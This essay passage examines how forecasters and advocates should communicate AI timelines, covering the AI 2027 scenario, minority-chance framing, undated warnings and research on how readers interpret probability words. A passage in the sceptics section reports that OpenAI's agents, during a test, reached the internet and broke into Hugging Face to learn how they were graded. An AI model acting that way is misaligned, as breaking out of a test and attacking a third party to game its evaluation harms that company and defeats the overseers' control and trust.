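Lifland's reply is a good defence of writing a detailed scenario, but it doesn't address how people read one. Anyone who leads with an early scenario has to assume that readers will use it to picture what could happen and look elsewhere for the probability, but some readers of *AI 2027* focused on the year instead.

### Early arrival leaves the least time

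The strongest reason to lead with an early date is that preparation may do the most good if AI arrives early. If AI arrives in 2027, few people will have worked on making it safe and governments will have done little, whereas by 2045 they will have had another 18 years to notice the problem, even if nobody warns them today. This may justify concentrating on the early case even if it is less likely.

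In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) argued that it was plausible that AI would be able to replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027. His argument did not depend on this being probable. He found the existing plans for that possibility insufficient for the stakes, and thought that acting without a clear plan was becoming "irresponsible".

Effort may not do more good in the early case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The note agrees that early arrival is more neglected and probably riskier, but argues that later arrival gives people more time to gather money, train researchers and understand the problem.

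The authors also ask how good the future would be if humans avoided an AI takeover. They worry that a few people would seize most of the power if AI arrived early, and that authoritarian countries would have more influence if it arrived late. On balance, they rate the future as 30–50% more valuable if AI arrived by 2035 than if it arrived by 2027.

This changes the calculation. Suppose someone could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI arrived by 2035. At the upper figure, work on the 2027 case would do more good only if it reduced the risk there by more than 1.5 points, before accounting for how likely each date is. If arrival around 2035 were twice as likely as arrival by 2027, the reduction would have to exceed 3 points.

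Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would clear the 1.5-point bar. For donors, the 2035 case still looks better, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. Most members of the public belong to neither group, and persuading the public tends to be slow. Forethought considers outreach to students and support for candidates for junior political office more valuable if AI arrives later. The argument for an early date is stronger when the scenario reaches people who can act quickly, as *AI 2027* did when Vance read it.

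Early preparation can still be useful if AI arrives late. Researchers who come together to work on the 2027 case can move on to other problems. But some projects for a later arrival also have to begin now, and concentrating on 2027 takes effort away from them.

### Waiting until early arrival is probable

Someone who waits to warn the public until AGI will probably arrive within two years may never give the warning. Under the invented forecast in the first section, the chance of arrival within two years is 14% at the start of 2025. If AGI does not arrive and the forecaster learns nothing else, that chance rises to 39% at the start of 2026 and 49% at the start of 2027, then falls to 43% a year later and keeps falling. Because it never exceeds 50%, the forecaster never warns the public, despite having given AGI a 73% chance of arriving by the end of 2030.

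Real forecasters do learn things, but they may learn them late. The *AI 2027* team published its scenario almost 33 months before the end of 2027. The latest update's authors all came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slowed down, but not until November 2026, with less than 14 months left. If the team had waited for that agreement before publishing, it would have given 19 months less warning.

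This is a good argument for speaking before early arrival becomes probable, but a weaker one for leading with the early date, because the team could have used those 19 months to warn that early arrival was possible but less likely than not.

### Whether the year in the title matters

Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, disliked the title *AI 2027*. In the comments on his December 2025 post, he accused the team of "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains, at the expense of "more cooperative actors". Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had objected before the launch.

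Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and is a professor of computer science at Harvard, thought the AI 2027 team's timelines were too aggressive but told Kokotajlo not to worry much about the title. He argued that if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody expects it to remain a "normal technology", nobody will hold the year against the team. If it has not, he said, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped.

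The first half of Barak's argument is persuasive, because people are unlikely to quibble about a title while AI is plainly transforming the world. The second half does not account for the possibility that AI still looks fairly ordinary at the end of 2027 and transforms the world in 2028 or 2029. In that case, the title "AI 2029" would have been right, and *AI 2027* would have been seen as wrong for the final year or two before transformative AI, when it most needed a hearing. The invented forecast gives 2028 and 2029 a combined probability of 26%, the same as 2027 alone.

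Some people might see a technology as ordinary even when it is close to transforming the world. Krishnan, for example, declared imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" after one disappointing product launch. Barak could answer that such a technology would not look ordinary, and perhaps to him it would not. But his argument also concerns only the authors' reputation, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about how the title would harm other people.

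Both ways of leading with an early date therefore depend on how audiences react if the date proves wrong. A forecaster who said "likely" can follow Habryka's advice and admit the error, but has to hope that people will trust the forecast less without dismissing the danger. An author who thought the year only plausible has no error to admit and could truthfully point to the footnote about medians in January 2028, but people who remembered only the title might take that for an excuse.

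## The case for presenting early arrival as a minority chance

Speakers can state their doubt about early arrival in the main message rather than in a footnote. In Wiblin's (2026) interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that transformative AI could well arrive before the current American presidential term ends in January 2029, but probably won't. He wants governments to prepare for the possibility anyway. The case for this framing is that it is more accurate than leading with an early date and gives the public nearly as good a reason to prepare.

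### Why the range should be wide

In his Forethought essay, Ord gives two reasons for spreading a forecast over many years. The first is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that almost everyone whose forecast falls outside it sees the question less clearly, but when equals disagree, the other person is right about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no individual is well placed to judge all their evidence.

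Ord's second reason is that the experts are unsure themselves. He divides Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 by presidential term, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Ord imagines a smart policymaker concluding from this that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". He thinks that undersells the forecast but is still a much better summary than "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five. Ord's own 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

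In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their ranges overlapped considerably. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

The argument from disagreement is weaker when the experts have not seen the same evidence. A forecaster who has read METR's report on the recent acceleration need not give full weight to a panel that answered six months before the report came out. The width of a forecast also depends on the milestone. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for automated coding was just over three years wide.

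A wide range also does not make early arrival a minority chance. The forecast that Ord divides up by term puts the chance of AGI below 50% by January 2029 but at 63% by January 2033. Speakers who call early arrival unlikely therefore have to say what they mean by "early".

### When a minority chance is enough

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if AI arrived early. (L is an average, since early arrival might also go well.) If the chance of early arrival is p, the precaution saves p × L on average, so it is worth taking when p is greater than C/L.

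The cheapest precaution in the first section costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100, so its threshold, C/L, is 5%. A government that takes it pays 5 to save an average of 20 if the chance of early arrival is 20%, or 60 if the chance is 60%. It should take the precaution in both cases, so a speaker who calls early arrival "likely" adds nothing to the case for it and risks being wrong about the date. If the precaution works only half the time, the threshold rises to 10%, still well below 20%.

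Scott Alexander applied this reasoning to the coronavirus in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). He blamed journalists for treating "probably not a disaster" as a reason for calm, but not for failing to foresee the pandemic, which the best forecasters had also missed. On 20 February 2020, superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later, and the count did pass that level. If the experts thought the chance was 10%, he wrote, that should have been the headline. He thought a 10% or 20% chance of averting catastrophe was enough to justify quarantine and social distancing. The forecaster Liptay made the same point when he told UnHerd that "you don't prepare for your 50% outcome".

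In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues for the general principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold, and a NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. NASA's management aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the rate nearer one in 100. Even on the engineers' figure, any given launch would very probably succeed, but waiting for warmer weather would have been a minor loss compared with seven lives.

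Critics of such arguments point out that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price agrees that this is a reasonable worry in general, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer, but it only establishes that the risk deserves attention, not how much anyone should give up to reduce it.

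The difference between a 20% and a 60% chance of early arrival can determine whether a drastic measure is worthwhile. Suppose a long pause in AI development would cause losses of 40, through delayed medicines and lost growth, but would prevent a loss of 100 if AI arrived early. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance of early arrival is above 40%. At 20%, it would cause twice the losses it prevents on average, while at 60% it would be justified. The probability can also matter for cheap measures if they compete for money. A precaution that costs 5 and prevents the same loss of 100 has an expected net benefit of 15 at 20% and 55 at 60%. A government that could gain 30 by spending the same money on flood defences should choose the AI precaution only at 60%.

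Some supporters of a pause would consider the figure of 100 far too low. Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence even though his median for transformative AI is 2038. He told Wiblin that a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, and if L is that large, even an expensive measure can have a low threshold. He also thinks that nobody has shown superintelligence to be safe and that most of humanity has not had a say. Those objections would apply in any year. Lifland and colleagues tie their case more closely to the date, writing that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development. Someone who put the chance of that at 20% could accept that conditional claim and still prefer to wait.

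### Warnings that come before the danger

An event with a 20% chance usually does not happen, so people who honestly warn of one will often look wrong. Alexander defends such people in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a doctor who advises a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine, then ignores the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg and is fine both times. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

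The doctor never said any of the smaller doses would kill. The danger grew with the dose, nobody knew which dose would be fatal, and a warning could help only if it came before that dose. Alexander thinks AI is similar. Some opponents of a California AI safety bill argued that advocates had worried about models trained with 10^23 operations, then 10^24, and had been wrong each time, so there was no reason to listen to them about 10^25. He replies that AI will be dangerous at some level of ability, and that it is worth checking repeatedly whether it has reached that level.

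He also uses the war in Ukraine to work out how much trust a listener should withdraw. Suppose that under one theory, each new type of weapon America sends carries a 2% chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon, that under another the chance is zero, and that a listener thinks the theories equally likely. After America sends three new types and Russia uses no nuclear weapon, the listener's confidence in the first theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%.

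The result is much less favourable at the probabilities people give for AI. Suppose an adviser gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each of the next three years, and a sceptic gives it no chance. The probability that AGI doesn't arrive in those three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, on the adviser's view and 100% on the sceptic's. If it doesn't arrive, a listener who began by giving the two views equal odds should now give the adviser's about a 34% chance of being right. If the adviser had said 60% a year, that figure would be 6%. An adviser who gives a minority chance should therefore lose some trust when AGI doesn't arrive, but less than one who says "likely".

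Alexander accepts that this defence does not cover everyone. His example is Penny Panic, who announces before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. That risk does not rise steadily from one election to the next, so her failed predictions count against her, especially if she gives high odds. Sceptics who doubt that more capable AI will be more dangerous may put AI warnings in the same category. An author who said that 2027 was the likely date cannot use the same defence as the doctor, who did not name a likely date.

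Critics already accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf. At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described "a crying wolf problem", in which people discount the warnings because new systems "keep not ending the world". But failed forecasts of catastrophe are hard to find. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, predicted AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043. The open letter that called for a six-month pause that year gave no date for a disaster. When OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019, it was worried about misinformation and other misuse. One AI safety advocate asked Twitter users for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that events had since disproved, and received none. This is weak evidence, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the advocate's followers were mostly sympathetic.

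Advocates have been less careful with their proposals. In 2023 the Future Society, a nonprofit, recommended strict safety rules for models trained with as few as 10^23 operations, a level that models already in public use had passed. People who hear repeated calls for emergency rules could understandably think that someone has predicted a disaster, even though proposing a rule doesn't mean predicting a disaster without it.

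Some people in AI safety have worried since 2023 that their warnings succeeded too early. If transformative AI is still 15 years away, the public will have years to enjoy the products and get used to the ordinary harms, and talk of extinction may look silly just as the danger becomes real. Others think AI will improve so visibly that nobody will laugh at the early warnings. That might be too hopeful, because a product can be impressive and also seem harmless. Neither side had measured how much trust people lose after a false alarm. The worried group advised telling the public plainly that dangerous AI may well be more than a decade away, but that work has to start now because the work will take a long time and the danger could come sooner.

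### Answering a friend who asks for a year

Few people think in probability distributions. After Ord published his essay, a reader asked him what to tell friends who wanted to know when AI would arrive. The reader had tried saying that it could well be between 2030 and 2040, but most people seemed to find this hopelessly vague. Ord said he did not yet know the best answer, but suggested saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" arrival by the end of the 2020s, and that it will most likely come in the 2030s if not sooner.

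Another participant proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. American universities describe their students' test scores in a similar way, and applicants seem to understand them. The reader replied that more than 90% of people would find three numbers more confusing than two.

Ord's sentence is easy to follow, but "can't rule out" could describe a 1% chance, and his own estimate is far higher. In about as many words, he could give his actual forecast of a one-in-five chance by 2031 and a better-than-even chance by 2040. Listeners could use that forecast without a graph, though people do not always take "one in five" at face value.

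A listener may also understand the number and do nothing. Alexander recalls that when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning in 2016, most people took this to mean that Trump probably wouldn't win. Alexander had also surveyed a forum about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future technology will revive them. Frequent users, many of whom had paid for cryonics, gave it a 12% chance of working, while a control group with no interest in signing up gave it 15%. Alexander thinks the control group treated anything under 50% as a no. This is only his guess, and the control group may simply have wanted revival less. But if he is right, many people who believe that AI has a minority chance of arriving early will do nothing about it.

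Ord expects some politicians to take "we don't know" as permission to assume whichever date is most convenient. In his volcano example, he told Wiblin that the town should instead plan for each date the experts find credible. It needs an evacuation plan because the eruption might come within a year, which would leave no time to build anything. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, since the eruption might be ten years away.

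The usual remedy is to recommend an action along with the probability. Alexander's example of how to do this is the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote on 6 February 2020 that the coronavirus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic, but that scenario is still in play". Piper followed this with an article urging readers to buy food and supplies, which was the right advice even though her forecast was wrong. Alexander does not show that Piper's readers bought the supplies, so the example is better evidence that one can write such a warning than that it works.

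### When the speaker's own estimate passes 50%

A speaker who thinks early arrival is more likely than not cannot honestly present it as a minority chance. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimates of the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 above 50%, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. If they now called it unlikely but worth preparing for, they would be understating their view to seem reasonable. Their estimates for AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 fall on both sides of 50%, so those below 50% should say "probably" about the superhuman researcher and "probably not" about white-collar automation.

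Eight days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was instead less likely than not, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slowed down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

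A speaker whose estimate rises from 45% to 55% has to replace "probably not" with "probably", although very few precautions depend on that difference. Near 50%, listeners learn more from the number than from the word. The advice to plan for several dates still applies above 50%, since a speaker who gives 2027 a 60% chance still gives 40% to something else. Mowshowitz rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan with no fallback if the crucial events come later.

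## The case for leaving dates out

Some people who speak publicly about AI would rather not say when transformative AI will arrive. Campaigners who want AI development stopped often think that dates distract from the reason for stopping it. Others fear that talk of an early date will attract more money to the field and make developers rush, or think the forecasts are too poor to be worth publicising.

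### A clear danger and an unknown date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put no year in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their online answer to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* distinguishes easy calls from hard calls. They say they know smarter-than-human AI would be lethal, but do not claim to know when someone will build it.

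Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw the nuclear chain reaction. When he wrote to warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The government would have found that date very useful, but it could act on the warning without it. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a strong chance that nobody will know the date for AI until it is too late for countries to respond. A government that waits for a date may therefore never act.

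Szilard did give a rough idea of timing, however. His letter, which Albert Einstein signed, said that a chain reaction could almost certainly be achieved "in the immediate future", which gave the president a reason to hurry. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that humanity should "react soon".

Yudkowsky complained that the title *AI 2027* staked credibility on a calendar year. He objects to dates more generally, and said in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that he had long been yelling at people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". He thinks it is better for a forecaster to say "I don't know" than something wrong.

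Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. Six days after *AI 2027* came out, she argued in *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) that the exact date hardly matters. In her view, people had known for at least two years that the risk was "too high and too close", and a good plan should not have to change whenever a forecast moves. One commenter agreed that if governments need policies for 90% unemployment, they need the same ones whether it is five years away or seven.

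Elmore also thinks dates lead people into bad decisions. She has seen people drop projects that might not peak until 2029 for quicker and worse ones, as if work counted only when finished before the median date. In her experience, timelines also frighten newcomers and give everyone else an "invitation to quibble". The arguments over Kokotajlo's mode and median support her point about quibbling. Yet she exempted *AI 2027* from her criticism because she thought it did much more than estimate a date.

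Warnings that leave out the date still draw criticism. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book called its central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard it is to give AI safe goals or whether a hostile AI could overthrow humanity. Another critic urged MIRI to say that experts disagree, rather than insist on near-certain doom. But these disputes are about the danger itself, which is what Yudkowsky and Elmore want people to argue about.

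A review of the same book, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, raises a bigger difficulty. The reviewer thinks most people are less scared than Yudkowsky because they don't really believe that anyone can or will build superintelligence, not because they are convinced it would go well. Such a reader could accept that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and still do nothing. To move that reader, an author has to argue that someone may well build it within a period the reader cares about, which is a claim about timing, as is Elmore's "too close".

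### Whether publicity speeds up the race

The blogger titotal, who had criticised the *AI 2027* models, asked under Elmore's post why AI safety advocates were trying to convince the public of short timelines at all. An investor who accepts the timeline but not the danger might rush to put money into AI, which would make timelines even shorter.

This worry is older than *AI 2027*. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's December 2025 post recalled a private 2018 talk by people close to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that the risk was high.

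A researcher who had published a paper on timelines told titotal that they had shared the worry before publishing but had seen little sign of harm since. Venture capitalists who heard the argument took it to mean that AI companies' revenue would grow a hundredfold. They wanted to fund start-ups that build products on existing models, because nearly all venture funds are too small to invest in the leading companies. The researcher noticed no jump in the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker. The researcher also found that persuading people of short timelines was almost the same as persuading them to care about the risk, but said the people who got in touch were not a fair sample.

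One paper's failure to move Nvidia's shares is weak evidence about the effect of years of publicity. But withholding dates would achieve much less now than in 2018, because the heads of AI companies announce early dates themselves and investors learn little from another one from a safety advocate.

The argument is more worrying when applied to governments. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (quoted in Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). The quoted remark contains no date, but a government that thinks the winner takes everything has a reason to race whether the prize is two years away or ten. A near date does make delay look riskier. Szilard's warning, which also had no date, helped to start the American bomb programme.

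An advocate can reduce this risk by saying what people should do because of the timeline. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed down. Christiano wants AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence midway through its development, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong.

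Christiano gave a very early date and asked for a pause. Someone else could give the same date and ask for a faster American programme. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is safer in this respect, because it implies that a country would gain nothing by winning the race.

### Sceptics of the forecasts

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an alternative, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean something like electricity or the internet. Narayanan compares the scale of AI's effects to that of the Industrial Revolution, so he and Kapoor do expect AI to be transformative. But they reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species that could take over soon after a laboratory creates it.

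Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a long chain of events connects a more capable model to a changed society. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives companies, institutions and governments many chances to intervene. They therefore worry less about how fast models improve. They want policymakers to prepare for surprises and give up "the false comfort of prediction".

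Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 story "eerily accurate", but say he got the direction of AI's social effects wrong overall, which he has conceded. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened by September 2025, but few expected some users to develop delusions while talking to flattering chatbots. Even if the public were given a correct date for AGI, they might therefore learn little from it about when or how their lives will change.

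Kapoor and Narayanan revised part of this view after the events of 2026. During a test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had given too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

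Those are substantial concessions. Kapoor and Narayanan had worried less about the speed of development because they thought harm comes at deployment, but these agents did harm before they were deployed. Still, Kapoor and Narayanan believe much of their framework has held up. The agents' misbehaviour was discovered while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious damage, which fits the gradual progress the two expect. They now call for urgent action because AI agents "might soon" make cyberattacks widespread. That is also a short timeline, although it concerns a narrower danger and gives no year.

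Two months earlier, in the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" some sharp break occurs, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. *AI 2027*, by contrast, forecasts a sharp break of this kind.

This condition exposes a problem with policies meant to work whatever the date. Elmore claims this for a pause, and Narayanan and Kapoor claim something similar for resilience, by which they mean the ability to adapt to unforeseen effects. A pause stops development of the most advanced models, while resilience lets development continue and manages the results. To choose between them, a government has to judge whether AI is likely to start improving itself rapidly, and whether that could happen before the government's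 defences are ready. Forecasts of AI timelines are attempts to answer those questions.

Narayanan also shares Elmore's concern about how people plan their lives. Someone who expects AI to replace them within a few years may rush to make money while their skills still have value. If AI turns out to amplify human work, they will have wasted what Narayanan considers perhaps the best time in history to learn. Elmore has met people who thought a PhD was obviously out of the question. In reply to her, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that training and building organisations could multiply a person's later influence about tenfold. By that estimate, these are worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that the added influence will come in time, assuming later work is as useful as work done today.

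Some sceptics have not changed their views. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a November 2026 talk to historians published by the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), described people as taking up AI in "the most normal way imaginable". That may be true of ordinary users, but it is little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

Other sceptics look at who benefits from the forecasts. O'Sullivan (2025) writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the technology industry's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The researchers who coined it in a 1955 grant proposal needed a label that would appeal to a funder. If she is right, a predicted arrival date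 for "AGI" may not refer to any particular event. Her objection is weaker against forecasts of a narrower milestone, such as automated coding.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) accused commentators of uncritically accepting the industry's story about powerful agents, when OpenAI had simply failed to restrict them properly. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that OpenAI was careless, but this does not reassure them, because carelessness becomes more dangerous as agents improve.

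A company's financial interest is a good reason to discount its forecasts, but not to believe the opposite. It also can't explain why Elmore, who wants the companies stopped, thinks the danger is close. Leaving out the dates wouldn't satisfy these critics either. Sinha objects to the whole image of superintelligent machines escaping human control, and Yudkowsky and Soares's undated warning depends on that image as much as *AI 2027* does.

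Some people in the AI safety community also have doubts. One writer on LessWrong complained that the community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into giving money or joining the work. The writer asked it to agree in advance on a time to stop and reconsider if the predicted events had not happened.

A commenter replied with an example. Suppose forecasters in 2025 expect most new cars to be self-driving by 2027, and in 2028 they expect it by 2030. One slip is hardly enough reason to bet one's life savings against 2030, and AI forecasts have more often moved earlier than later. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to dismiss the forecasts today. The writer liked the comparison but asked when people who keep betting that most new cars will soon drive themselves, and keep losing, should stop and ask what they are doing wrong. Advocates who never give a date cannot answer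 that, because nothing that fails to happen will count against them.

### Who needs a date

A commenter, tlevin, told Elmore that several practical decisions depend on timing. Advocates need one political strategy if the current American administration will make the most important choices about AI, and a different one if its successors will. Timing also affects whether donors should spend now and whether a young researcher should go to graduate school. Another commenter suggested that people who want political influence should focus more on Republicans if they expect transformative AI by January 2029. All these people need a rough probability for each period rather than a single year. Elmore and tlevin agreed that people plan too much around the median.

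Even campaigners for a pause may need a forecast. Another participant raised the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving at tremendous speed and a pause would matter most. Elmore thinks it is a mistake to try to time the campaign this way. She argues that the public needs years to get used to the idea, and that a movement gains influence by using the influence it has. One of her supporters cited American presidents, who tend to gain influence when they get laws through Congress. But that example involves success, and a campaign that demands a pause and fails to get it might not benefit in the same way.

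Elmore can find better support in a recent conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that their host had expected a debate but they agreed on much more than that. Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. They did not consider this a huge difference, and both thought society needed a sensible plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty would be necessary. However, both think the chance is large, so their agreement does not show that the date is irrelevant to someone who puts the chance at 1%.

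Todd and tlevin also reminded Elmore that most people are not immersed in AI and do not know the arguments for short timelines. In tlevin's view, careful forecasts have already made people in government pay attention to the risks when they would otherwise have been busy with other problems. Elmore accepted that not everyone knows enough yet, but she would rather win over the public first and let politicians follow. She thinks timelines are a poor way to persuade either group, whereas tlevin thinks a specific forecast might help people stop feeling that AI is "vaguely inevitable" and that nothing can be done.

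### Dates that nobody states

Yudkowsky's critics doubt that he has avoided giving dates. In the discussion of his December post, one critic pointed out that in 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted that parents conceiving that day "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. A child conceived then would start kindergarten in about September 2028. If "a fair chance" means roughly even odds, the tweet implies a median date of late 2028 for human extinction.

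Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report put the median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI at 2050. Yudkowsky said in his defence that he had told her neither of them knew the date, but that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long. He accepts that there is "a certain justice" in such a demand, since anyone who rejects an estimate should be willing to say whether it is too high or too low.

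"Too long" is a vague forecast, since it fits a median of 2030 or of 2045. The bet commits Yudkowsky to more, because a person who takes even odds in order to win should think the event at least about as likely as not. But a bet on the end of the world is a strange case, since nobody can collect afterwards. The tweet is the weakest evidence of the three, because Yudkowsky wrote it to dampen the excitement about ChatGPT and "a fair chance" could mean many things.

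The critic also inferred from Yudkowsky's silence that he expected early dates. Yudkowsky had attacked forecasts of 2050 at length but, as far as the critic knew, had pushed back against very early ones only in that tweet. The critic thought it close to even odds that AI capable of destroying humanity would arrive after 2037, which would make Yudkowsky's implied dates less accurate than Cotra's explicit one. A speaker cannot entirely prevent such inferences. People who hear someone call for an emergency halt to AI will assume that the speaker expects dangerous AI fairly soon, and they will usually be right.

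Readers could draw the same inference from Yudkowsky and Soares's own answer about when dangerous AI will arrive. They write that nobody knows, and that it might take "another ten years" or the breakthrough might come tomorrow. They offer these only as possibilities, but a reader who wants a date could easily conclude that dangerous AI will arrive within ten years.

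## How lay readers take small probabilities of severe outcomes

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of surpassing humans by the end of 2027. The forecaster could write that AI "could surpass humans by 2027", that it is "unlikely to surpass humans by 2027", or that there is "a 20% chance" of it. All three fit the forecast, but readers may form quite different ideas of how probable the event is and whether to prepare for it. Psychologists have studied such differences for decades, mostly with forecasts about illness, the climate and consumer products.

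### How many numbers fit one word

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people eight sentences from American intelligence reports, including a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant. The researchers could compare these ranges with the intended ones because American intelligence agencies have an official scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5–20%.

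Overlap here means the range two estimates share, divided by the full range they cover together. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 of the 19 points they cover, an overlap of about 53%. Participants who saw only the words had an average overlap of 32%. The average rose to 66% when the official range appeared in brackets after the phrase. Putting the scale behind a link or in a pop-up box helped much less, partly because only about half the participants ever looked at it.

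Participants varied most in their interpretation of "unlikely". Their best estimates for it averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 points for "likely", so 10% and 45% were both ordinary answers. Two people who read that AI is "unlikely" to surpass humans by 2027 could have those two numbers in mind and disagree about a precaution without noticing that they had understood the forecast differently.

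Adding the numbers clearly helps, but 66% is not very impressive when the sentence gives the right answer. The participants had also volunteered to hear more about a research project, and those who were better with numbers stayed closer to the official scale, so the general public would probably do worse.

Official scales define the same words differently. "Unlikely" means 0–33% on the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, and 10–40% on NATO's. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reports that one health authority recommended calling any medical risk above 1% "high", but students and even doctors take "high risk" to mean about 40–50%. Teigen also cites an intelligence analyst who considered "it cannot be ruled out" too indeterminate to be useful. That objection would also apply to Ord's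 suggestion of telling friends that leading forecasters "can't rule out" transformative AI by the end of the 2020s.

Readers can interpret a vague probability word to fit what they already believe. People who accept climate change read higher probabilities into the IPCC's warnings than sceptics do. Wintle and colleagues found no such link between readers' politics and their best estimates of the probabilities in intelligence reports. Nobody has shown which pattern readers of AI forecasts follow, but many of them have already taken sides.

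### When "unlikely" suggests "never"

People use "unlikely" differently when they can see a whole range of outcomes. In one series of experiments, participants looked at a chart of how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and completed the sentence "It is unlikely that the battery will last ... hours". They typically picked a duration longer than any battery in the sample had lasted. If they had used "unlikely" to mean a chance of about 20%, they would have picked a duration that about a fifth of the batteries had reached.

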